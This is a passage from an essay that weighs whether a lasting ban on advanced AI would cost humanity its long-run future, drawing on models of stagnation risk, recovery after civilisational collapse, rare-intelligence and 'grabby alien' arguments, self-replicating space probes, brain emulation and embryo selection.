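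This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a weaker one against a ban on AI alone. In the model, all technologies speed up or slow down together, as they do in Ord's advancements. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that people might do better by supporting vaccines and discouraging research that makes viruses easier to engineer. If AI is unusually dangerous, holding it back while other research continues could also be better than changing the pace of all technologies together.

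The conclusion also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies, as it may with superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that complete stagnation is then safest, and that faster progress can raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) emphasise that stagnation isn't perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically above zero and could easily be high. Nuclear weapons already meet that condition, but the result doesn't show whether the growth should include AI.

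The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth will make humanity safe. In *High risk, low reward*, he objects to an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model, in which consumption drives the risk, because the dangers people worry about most, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. The newer model partly meets this objection, because technology raises the risk directly. But Thorstad also points out that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

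His most convincing objection is that the good result depends on wise policy. Each country bears only a fraction of the world's risk, so it would rather let others pay for safety, and politicians must think about the next election. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, added that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the further problem that AI systems could have their values locked in before anyone realises how much danger growth is causing, and the risk might then never fall.

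Thorstad also uses high background risk against the idea that the future is astronomically valuable. If every century has the same value v, and humanity has the same chance k of dying out in each, the expected value of the future is

V = v × (1 − k) / k

If k is 20%, the future is worth only four more centuries like this one. If k is 7.4%, as Ord's judgments imply without AI, it is worth about 12.5 such centuries. On these numbers, waiting is still dangerous, but humanity would lose far less by it than Bostrom's estimates suggest, because it would probably die out long before it settled the galaxies.

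People who want AI built for the sake of the long-run future therefore have to make a rather strong claim. For humanity to last a billion years on average, its yearly risk has to be about one in a billion, which is 800,000 times lower than 0.08%. If AI made the world ten or a hundred times safer, humanity would still survive for only 12,500 or 125,000 years on average.

Thorstad accepts that the future could have enormous value if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, assuming the risk eventually drops to 0.01% per century. The cut would be worth 160 centuries like the present one if the danger lasted two centuries, three such centuries if it lasted 20, and a tenth of one if it lasted 50. If the danger lasts a long time, humanity is so unlikely to reach safety that surviving one more century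 hardly improves its prospects.

A long ban would have this effect if AI were the way out. At a risk of 7.4% per century, humanity has an 86% chance of surviving two more centuries, a 46% chance of surviving ten and a 2% chance of surviving fifty. If neither AI nor anything else were the way out, the length of the ban would make little difference to the very long run.

Ruling out either possibility would be overconfident. Even a 1% chance that AI would make humanity safe for a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with 1,250 years at a constant annual risk of 0.08%. Someone who judges by expected value can therefore accept most of Thorstad's doubts and still think that never having AI would be a great loss.

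In a footnote, Thorstad mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every existential risk, but he says the question is too complicated for one paper. An entity that kept the risk near one in a billion for a billion years would also be a lock-in, so the value of that safe future would depend on what the entity allowed people to do.

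## Could anyone else build it after a collapse or extinction?

If civilisation collapsed or humanity went extinct under a ban on AI, others could still get the chance to build advanced AI. Human survivors might rebuild, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from another star might settle the space we left empty.

### Did Earth only ever have one chance?

The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought that nobody on Earth would get a second chance. In his 1964 book *Of Men and Galaxies*, quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he wrote that any species needs coal, oil and high-grade metal ores to climb from primitive conditions to high technology, and that we have exhausted them or soon will. He called this "a one-shot affair" and thought the same would be true on every other planet.

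His argument is weakest on metals, because mining moves them without destroying them. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that a thousand years from now, survivors could use methods from the 1600s to smelt the steel frame of a ruined skyscraper. Even badly corroded metal would be a rich ore.

It is less clear whether survivors would have enough accessible coal. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse under Dartnell's supervision, points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States. In 2018 it produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850, and because it is a surface mine, people could work it without advanced technology. Dartnell adds that China and Russia have a lot of coal near the surface. But A Happier World, in a video based on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, warns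 that easily accessible coal is disappearing fast and that a small surviving population would find it very hard to industrialise without it. So Hoyle could still be right if a collapse came late enough. If the world banned AI for two centuries and burned coal throughout, the survivors of a collapse after that would be much worse off than the survivors of a collapse tomorrow.

Dartnell agrees with Hoyle about oil, since little of what remains is easy to reach. Survivors could run some engines on alcohol or wood gas, though growing enough crops to fuel a single car takes a lot of land. They could also generate electricity without fossil fuels by attaching a generator to a medieval-style windmill or waterwheel. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year when researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European's way of life uses about 40,000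 a year, counting all kinds of energy, so people would need roughly one such windmill each to live as Europeans do now.

The harder problem is intense heat, which people need to make steel and cement. Charcoal can provide it, and Brazil already makes much of its steel that way. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, which would give a small population plenty of wood. As the population grew, it would face the same shortage as Elizabethan England, where towns had cut down the nearby forests and fuel became expensive. England turned to coal, but a society without it would have to grow more slowly or find a better way of concentrating sunlight.

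On this evidence, Hoyle's argument is probably wrong for a first collapse in the near future. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to recover once or even a few times, but she is much less sure there are enough to recover many times. Hoyle's argument is therefore stronger for a civilisation that keeps collapsing.

### How long would recovery take?

No recorded disaster comes close to the kind of collapse in question. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population, and A Happier World reports that no collapse so far has killed more than 20%. If a catastrophe killed 99%, about 80 million people would remain. That is roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but these survivors would have books.

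Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry places could last for centuries. But they would not preserve much of the skill in medicine or science, which passes from person to person, and small groups lose skills easily. People on one Pacific archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete for well over a thousand years, even though they had the Pantheon in Rome as an example. Dartnell also thinks ordinary libraries are badly organised for rebuilding, since they explain how people do things now and leave out the intermediate steps.

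The estimates below all start from the pessimistic assumption that survivors fall back to hunting and gathering.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Jehn | Each stage takes about as long as it typically did, in a good climate | About 5,000 years (3,400 to 8,500) |
| Rodriguez, best guess | Books and ruins speed things up | 100 to 3,700 years |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic guess | The same, but the first industrial revolution was lucky | 1,000 to 33,000 years |
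| Rodriguez, rough upper bound | Recovery takes as long as all of human history | About 250,000 years |

Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* estimates the recovery time by adding up three stages. Archaeological evidence suggests about 2,000 years for the move from foraging to established farming. Data on 23 regions suggest another 2,500 for early farming societies to reach pre-industrial complexity, and European employment records suggest about 500 more to reach a modern economy. China moved most of its workers off the land in only 50 years, but it could copy countries that had already industrialised. Much of the gap between Jehn's and Rodriguez's estimates arises because Jehn assumes that survivors would have nobody to copy, whereas Rodriguez thinks they could learn a great deal from what we left behind.

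Rodriguez first estimates how long industrialisation might take if history ran again. She assumes that the right conditions turn up at random, after about 10,000 years of farming on average. If only one history in ten would have industrialised as soon as ours did, the average rises to about 90,000 years. She then divides the average time by a factor of between 3 and 90 for the advantages survivors would have. She admits this factor is very speculative. The largest part, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times, comes from her guess that useful institutions and values would survive the collapse.

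Whether recovery happens at all matters much more for the long-run future than how long it takes. Even a delay of 250,000 years would put only about 5 in 100,000 of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so the differences between these estimates hardly matter.

Rodriguez estimates the odds by setting recovery against natural extinction, in the same way as the previous section set reopening against background risk. If recovery takes 30,000 years on average and natural extinction would take 14,000, recovery comes first with probability

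(1/30,000) / (1/30,000 + 1/14,000) = 32%

This is close to her worst case, because it assumes a natural extinction rate so high that humanity's long survival almost rules it out. With the lower rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, her estimate of the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%.

The previous section considered a ban with a 0.01% yearly chance of ending by itself, a 0.08% yearly background risk and a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse. Assuming every recovery led back to AI, the chance of ever reopening would be 56% if 97% of collapses led to recovery, and 22% if only 32% did.

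These high odds may be too high. They leave out human-made dangers, and people who rebuilt an industrial world could build nuclear weapons again. Rodriguez wrote her work as a rough draft in 2019 and 2020, and when she published it she said permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her. Her main worry was extreme global warming, which could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

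Farming is also where Rodriguez and Jehn disagree most. People began farming independently in several regions soon after the last ice age ended, and she infers that they will do so again wherever the climate allows. Jehn points out that modern humans had already existed for some 200,000 years without farming, which could mean that the step is unlikely. He accepts that a stable climate may explain the timing, but doubts that we will leave one behind. He thinks survivors would probably get back to a pre-industrial level, but is quite uncertain about anything further.

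The industrial revolution provides even less evidence, because it happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song China came close, which would suggest that the conditions aren't rare. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez replies that we can learn little from a single origin, because by the 18th century ideas spread too quickly for a second region to industrialise independently.

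Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past and possible future collapses. In a comment on the A Happier World video, he wrote that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Rodriguez and MacAskill agree, but these views aren't independent, because Belfield advised Rodriguez on her research, and she and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book.

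### From factories to chips

At least with today's methods, building advanced AI requires enormous numbers of computer chips as well as an industrial economy. Neither Rodriguez nor Jehn estimates how long it would take to produce those chips.

Dartnell comes closest to the question when he discusses solar panels. He would like survivors to skip coal and go straight to solar power, but he doubts that they could. Solar cells need extremely pure silicon, and purifying it takes essentially the same technology as making microchips. That requires a society that already has plenty of energy and advanced industry. Chips would therefore come late in any recovery, however good the instructions were.

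Advanced computer chips came late the first time too. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, nearly two centuries after Britain began to industrialise, and the chips behind today's AI came more than 70 years later. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on thousands of suppliers.

Ruins would also be less useful for rebuilding chips than for rebuilding engines. Someone who takes apart an abandoned car can see what the piston and the crank do. The smallest parts of a modern chip are narrower than the wavelength of visible light, so an ordinary light microscope can't show them. Even a perfect diagram of the chip would not show how to build the machines that made it.

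A small population could not support so much specialised work. The world had about three billion people around 1960, when companies were starting to make integrated circuits. If 80 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, it would take about 360 years to reach three billion. They might be able to make chips with fewer people, since they would already know that chips were possible and roughly how they worked.

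None of this looks like a permanent barrier. Silicon comes from sand, and chipmaking depends far more on skill and organisation than on the fuels Hoyle worried about. Rebuilding the industry could add centuries, or even a few thousand years, without changing the long-run outcome much. But it also adds steps at which a recovery could stall, so regaining advanced AI must be somewhat less likely than regaining factories.

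Survivors might also choose not to build AI, and if they blamed technology for the catastrophe, they might reject machines altogether. Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every group would have to agree, and nobody could force the rest to comply without the weapons and surveillance that only advanced technology provides. Her argument is weaker for AI alone, since a society could refuse to build it and still have electricity, medicine and engines. But to rule out AI permanently, every later society would have to keep refusing for as long as it survived.

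Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Those systems could be much worse for future progress than today's. A rebuilt civilisation might have every machine we have and use advanced AI for purposes we would hate.

### Would another species get there?

If humanity died out, another species would have to evolve the ability to build technology. This could happen only after extinction, because people living under a permanent ban would still occupy the planet and would probably not let a rival emerge.

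Hoyle's argument that no later species could succeed, "however competent", works poorly over tens of millions of years. The coal in the North Antelope Rochelle mine formed roughly 60 million years ago, after the dinosaurs had died out. Another intelligent species might take just as long to appear, and by then new coal could have formed and movements of the Earth's crust could have exposed new ores.

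The physicist Brandon Carter gave a more serious reason for doubt in 1983. He pointed out that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as a star like the Sun lasts. These timescales have no obvious connection, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves early in the Earth's habitable period. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the rare exceptions would produce it late. We appeared fairly late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

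Biologists can describe this using "hard steps", changes that would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life, the first complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. If evolution has to pass n hard steps in order, the chance that it has passed them all by time t is proportional to t^n. With four steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 16 times the chance.

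On the lucky planets where all n steps happen within a habitable period of length T, the average time left afterwards is

T / (n + 1)

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the estimates in an earlier section give plants another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. This makes T roughly 5.9 to 6.4 billion years and implies two or three hard steps. With only one billion years left, the same calculation gives four or five. One planet's history can't determine n precisely, but a longer future for Earth weakens Carter's case because it implies fewer hard steps.

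In their 2021 paper *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall extended the argument. They used the dates of several major transitions as well as our own arrival, and assumed very little in advance about how long each should take. They found that the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also listed what could overturn this result, including evidence that a transition had happened more than once, or a model that explained the long delays without rare chance events.

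Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright offered such a model in their 2025 paper, *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life*, and suggested that there may be no hard steps at all. The Earth had too little oxygen for large animals for much of its history, so complex life may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. A transition may also look unique only because other lineages made the same change and then died out, or because the first to make it kept out latecomers.

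If humans went extinct, complex cells, sex and animals would probably survive, so most of the early transitions would not need repeating. The chance of a successor species that builds technology therefore depends on how long it takes for one to evolve from other animals. If that takes 100 million years on average, it will almost certainly happen again during the 1.35 billion years that plants may have left. If it takes a billion years, the chance is 74%. At 10 billion years it falls to 13%, and at 100 billion to about 1%.

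Changes in the environment seem to explain the delay before animals appeared better than the delay between animals and technology. Animals had enough oxygen for several hundred million years before humans appeared, and only one species is known to have developed cumulative technology. This history leaves the chance of a successor very uncertain, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence did evolve, however unlikely that was. An estimate based on the timing alone, such as an average wait of around 500 million years and a 93% chance of a successor, ignores this selection effect.

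Bostrom points out that many disasters capable of killing every human would also kill the great apes and our other close relatives, which would make a successor less likely. But the apes' survival might help less than it seems, because chimpanzees have had as long as we have since our lines separated and haven't developed anything like our technology.

After 100 million years, only about 2% of the galaxies now reachable would be out of reach, so a successor species could still have a vast future. Bostrom's worry that it might lack the qualities we value would remain, since it could be clever enough to settle galaxies but incapable of friendship or joy. It would probably share some of our values, because any species that builds up knowledge over generations presumably has to cooperate and care for its young, but that wouldn't guarantee what it would do with superintelligence.

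### Would someone else fill the space?

If other civilisations exist, our absence could matter much less. Astronomers have seen no sign of any, which many people find surprising in such a large universe. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked where everybody was.

Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the surprise at seeing no other civilisations comes from mishandling uncertainty. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. They use a single best guess for each factor, although scientists' uncertainty about some of them covers many orders of magnitude.

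A simplified example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose the chance of a civilisation around a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and if that rate were certain, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 10^43. But several factors could easily be well below 0.1 at once, and allowing for this raises the chance of an empty galaxy to about 21%.

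Using more realistic ranges and accounting for the fact that we see no other civilizations, Sandberg and his co-authors put the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for our galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. These figures depend heavily on their assumptions about how life begins, a process nobody has observed. Sandberg and Drexler also worked on the 2021 hard-steps paper, so the two results come from overlapping groups.

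Robin Hanson also starts from hard steps but reaches a very different conclusion. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson call a civilisation "loud" or "grabby" if it expands rapidly, visibly changes the regions it takes over and prevents new civilisations from arising there.

Hanson and his co-authors begin by asking why we appeared so early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, and the chance of passing n hard steps within time t grows with t^n, so most civilisations should appear on long-lived planets far in the future. Yet we appeared when the universe was only about 14 billion years old. They suggest that grabby civilisations will have filled the universe long before that distant future, leaving no room for newcomers, so anyone in our position would have to appear early.

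Their model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often grabby civilisations appear, and how fast they expand. They estimate the first from the history of life on Earth and the second from our own date of arrival. We see no grabby civilisations in the sky, from which they infer that such civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. Light from one would then reach us only shortly before its settlers did. On these estimates:

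- Grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume.
- Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- If our descendants expand, they will meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

If our descendants stayed at home, their neighbours would have to cross the whole gap alone. This would take about twice as long as if both expanded towards each other at the same speed, but the neighbours would eventually settle our region too.

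The argument assumes that we are early, which is open to doubt. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that we don't look especially early if there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. The recent estimates for the Earth's plants are compatible with two steps, and Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors predicted that planets around the smallest and longest-lived stars would prove uninhabitable. If the two-step count and this prediction are both right, we may not look early enough to need grabby aliens as an explanation. Mills and his co-authors would reject the hard steps altogether, though long-lived stars could still make us look early without them.

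If Hanson's picture is right, never building AI would take very little from intelligence as a whole, because other civilisations would use the galaxies a little later. Humanity would lose its own share, but that share would be much smaller than the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe. A civilisation with 30 million galaxies would have about 1/670 of that total, and a civilisation with 100,000 would have 1/200,000.

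But nobody should be certain of that picture, and much of the expected loss remains because we may be alone. Suppose the chance that we are alone is 39%, the bottom of the range that Sandberg and his co-authors give, and that otherwise aliens would fill the reachable universe completely. Someone who cares equally about all intelligent life should then expect 39% of the loss they would expect if we were certainly alone. For the expected loss to be a hundred times smaller, the chance that we are alone would have to be about 1%.

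The result is nearly the same for someone who cares only about what humanity's descendants achieve. The 39% chance that there is nobody else, which would leave them 20 billion galaxies, contributes 7.8 billion galaxies in expectation. The 61% chance that others exist, which would leave them 30 million, adds only about 18 million. The first case therefore accounts for more than 99% of the expected total.

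Both calculations are simplified. Even if we are alone now, other civilisations could appear over the next several billion years and take some of the galaxies. But aliens might exist and never expand, perhaps because they had banned AI themselves. Bostrom's doubt about a successor species applies even more strongly to aliens, because they would share no ancestors with us and might value nothing that we do.

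Intelligence might evolve on Earth again even if the rest of the universe has none. Life might very rarely begin, but intelligence might evolve fairly easily wherever animals exist. In that case, the Earth could be the only place in the reachable universe where a second civilisation could arise, and a catastrophe that killed every human but spared other animals would be far less final than one that sterilised the planet.

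## Does a great long-run future need advanced AI?

In Bostrom's estimates of the long-run future, almost everyone lives around other stars or in computers powered by them. So whether a great future needs advanced AI depends mostly on whether humanity could settle space and fill it with worthwhile lives without AI.

### What it takes to settle other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation with the resources of a single star could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that aliens could easily have reached us, which makes it more puzzling that we see none.

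Their plan relies on von Neumann probes, machines that use the materials they find to build copies of themselves and much else. Each launch only has to deliver a small "replicator", the part that does the copying.

The energy comes from the Sun. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors, starting with one square kilometre of panels on the planet's surface. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a tenth of the power from those panels could lift about 33 kilograms of material into space every second. Five years of lifting would supply enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors, which would beam power back to the mine, letting it work hundreds of times faster. About six of these five-year rounds would use up the planet. In their own, more detailed model, the process takes 31 years.

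Electromagnetic guns or lasers can launch the probes without fuel, but the probes need fuel to stop, and better engines let them travel faster. The last two columns below show how long it would take to launch probes to every galaxy in range if the swarm spent all its power on launches.

| Braking engine | Speed, as a share of light's | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
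|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 30-gram replicator is a guess based on seeds and bacteria. The 500-tonne replicator comes from a cautious design Robert Freitas published in 1980. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which is one reason their totals are well below Ord's 20 billion.

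"Eternity in Six Hours" describes its assumptions about engine efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of its plan. At 99% of the speed of light, a tiny grain could destroy a probe, so the plan sends 40 to each galaxy. If space contained ten times as much of the larger dust, even getting beyond the Local Group would be difficult. We would then lose far less by never building AI, because AI couldn't get to most of the reachable universe either.

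### Would narrow automation be enough?

Narrow automation, meaning machines that do particular jobs well but can't do most human intellectual work, might be enough for the work around the Sun. Mercury is about 4 to 12 light minutes from Earth, so engineers could step in whenever the mining machines got stuck, and the launches mostly require precise aim.

Arrival is much harder. The replicator would have to choose a star, land on an asteroid, extract what it needed, and build collectors, launchers and new probes. It would have to deal with every unexpected problem by itself, because a call for help from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take 2.5 million years to reach us.

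This may not require much intelligence. Bacteria copy themselves without understanding anything, and a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Freitas's design needed only what Armstrong and Sandberg call "basic AI". Designers could also send a library of instructions, since a gram of diamond could in theory store about 20 times as much data as people had stored in total by around 2011.

But an acorn grows only in conditions much like those in which its ancestors evolved, and it can make only an oak. A replicator would have to build a whole industrial economy from unfamiliar rock. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials, even on Earth with engineers there to help.

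Armstrong and Sandberg's paper can't show whether a great long-run future needs advanced AI, because they assume that people can automate any task anyone can perform. If that includes intellectual work, they are in effect assuming advanced AI. They allow for unusual kinds of AI, such as programmed cells or modified animal brains, and expect people to have some form of AI within a few thousand years.

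Human crews could also take the place of AI on interstellar probes. A ship with human couples, life support and a factory would count as a von Neumann probe, although it would weigh thousands of tonnes and conflict might break out among the crew. The nearest stars are only a few light years away, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that fairly slow starships could settle the Milky Way's disc within 50 million to a billion years. Reaching Andromeda seems hopeless for a living crew, because the trip would take 5 million years at half the speed of light.

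Settling only the Milky Way would still be an enormous future. Bostrom's figure of 10^34 years of biological human life assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. On the same assumption, the Milky Way's 2.5 × 10^11 stars would support 2.5 × 10^26 years of life. That is 250 million times what Earth could support, but only one part in 40 million of Bostrom's total. Someone who says that a great future needs AI has to explain why a settled Milky Way wouldn't be great enough.

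Automated probes would also have to carry or create someone to live in the places they built. Bostrom gives a rich civilisation of unconscious machines as an example of a flawed realisation, since arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. A probe could carry human genetic information and grow people from it, but machines would then have to raise the first children, which would probably take much of the understanding that narrow automation lacks.

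### Could emulated people do the work?

An emulated human mind could run a probe and live at its destination. Whole-brain emulation means reproducing a brain on a computer so that the copy behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with simulation, which only has to match the original's behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make something up.

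Researchers need a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a model that combines the two. Mapping has advanced quickly. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's central nervous system in June 2026. The map covers about 160,000 neurons. In September, another team published a map of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals.

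The map is still a long way from an emulation, because it leaves out much of the cells' electrical behaviour and chemistry. Within days, a developer had connected a simulation of the male fly's neurons to the video game DOOM. But as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out, developers had chosen which cells would control moving and shooting, so this wasn't a digital fly playing a game.

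Recording living brains is harder than mapping dead ones. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its 300 neurons, and only for a few minutes. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 GPUs, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. The simulation ran at 1/120 the speed of a real brain, and the team had to guess the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

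Learning may be the hardest brain function to reproduce. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong memo from 2026, points out that most brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it would be useless for running a factory around another star. Scientists can't yet track how individual connections throughout a living brain change over hours or days, which makes it hard to find the rules that govern those changes.

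Schons thinks that if researchers succeed with small brains first, the first human emulation could optimistically arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but it could also take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a serious effort could perhaps speed things up. Even if emulation took until 2100, it would arrive well before a ban on advanced AI had lasted long enough to foreclose the long-run future.

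Successful emulation would greatly weaken the claim that a great future needs AI of some other kind. Bostrom's largest estimate, 10^54 years of life, counts emulated human brains and includes no superintelligent minds. Emulated settlers would also be easy to transport. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes per brain, so a gram of diamond could store emulations of everyone in Britain. At the memo's figure of 3 to 5 petabytes per brain, it could still store one to two million people.

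But emulated people could do nearly all human intellectual work on a computer, which makes them advanced AI in everything but origin. Copies of a talented programmer could also work on designing other kinds of AI. So a world that allowed emulation would either already have advanced AI or have a good chance of getting it soon.

### Could people become clever enough?

Parents who use IVF can already choose between embryos on the basis of genetic scores. The average gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is

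gain = i × s

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among the embryos, and i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of them should exceed the average. For ten embryos i is about 1.54, and for a hundred it is about 2.51. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points with ten embryos and 18.8 with a hundred.

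Actual genetic scores predict intelligence much less well. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that parents selecting embryos could expect a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. By 2025, companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling embryo scores for intelligence. Such small gains in the few families who pay for them would hardly change what humanity can achieve.

Repeated embryo selection might raise intelligence much more. Laboratories would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them, and select again, producing several generations without waiting for children to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds could add up to 130 IQ points, though IQ scores mean little that far above anyone who has ever lived. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but by 2025 nobody had done the same with humans. Gene editing could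 in principle also raise intelligence, but scientists would have to change a great many genes, most of which have tiny effects that are hard to measure.

According to Bostrom, the genetically engineered geniuses that Yudkowsky and Soares want would help the world through the transition to superintelligence. Much smarter people might learn to build it safely, and they would presumably have ordinary human motives, which nobody can yet guarantee in an AI.

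The plan would require a ban on AI to hold for more than three decades, even if the first generation were clever enough, because a child conceived in 2035 wouldn't turn 25 until 2060. Governments would also have to relax their restrictions on editing embryos while keeping the ban on AI. High intelligence doesn't make people cautious or cooperative, so some of these people might help a government break the ban.

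The plan ends with superintelligence, so it isn't a way to have a great future without AI. If governments permanently banned enhancement as well as AI, the loss could be greater than from an AI ban alone. Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Could ordinary science get there slowly?

Human researchers with limited AI could keep making progress, and slowness would hardly matter on a cosmic scale. The danger is that progress keeps slowing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their estimates for the American economy imply that each time productivity doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes roughly eight times as many researchers.

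If this pattern continued and the number of researchers never changed, productivity after t years would be higher than today's by a factor of

(1 + 3 × g × t)^(1/3)

where g is the present growth rate. With g at 1% a year, productivity would roughly triple in 1,000 years, rise almost sevenfold in 10,000 and rise 31-fold in a million. Steady growth of 1% would produce the same 31-fold rise in about 345 years.

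A few decades of data can't reliably predict the next million years, and economic productivity is a poor guide to whether people could build a starship. But the example shows how a society could keep making discoveries forever and still take an extremely long time to reach technological maturity. Humanity would be very unlikely to survive a million years at a background risk of 0.08% a year, so slow science is enough only if people find another way to make the world much safer.

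More people, enhanced people or better narrow tools could speed up research. Bostrom also accepts that specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might produce treatments for ageing. Such treatments would give people less reason to hurry towards superintelligence to save their own lives, because more of them could survive a long wait.

### Being unable to build it and refusing to

Under Bostrom's definition, a civilisation that chooses not to build superintelligence may still be technologically mature if, for example, it could build it within a year, but a civilisation that never learns how to build it has stagnated.

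For the long-run future, a ban on using superintelligence is therefore less dangerous than a ban on learning how to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on learning, which would also cover research into better algorithms. They have a good reason, because a ban that keeps the option of building superintelligence open is harder to enforce. If a civilisation could build it within a year, a single reckless group might do so.

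People who refuse to build advanced AI can later change their minds, so at first they lose only time. If a regime or an ideology prevented them from reversing that choice, the loss could become permanent, even if people still knew how to build the technology.

Bostrom argues that a mature civilisation would be unlikely to ruin itself later, partly because it would be superintelligent or could consult superintelligent advisers. That reason might not apply to a civilisation that refused to build superintelligence. Such a civilisation would still be protected by living in many places, because a disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone, but it would be less secure than the mature civilisation he describes.

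### One ban could close several routes

Emulation needs much of what an AI ban would restrict. Schons estimates that running a human-scale brain model would take 20,000 GPUs, and the LessWrong memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Both estimates draw on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so they aren't independent. The memo's calculation also comes from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote. But even 10,000 GPUs is 625 times the 16 advanced chips that MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep outside monitored buildings.

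Governments could license a few data centres for emulation, but inspectors would have to distinguish brain models from other AI. Emulation research also depends on narrow AI. Google's PATHFINDER, which traces neurons through brain images, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. A ban that stopped work on such tools could delay emulation by decades.

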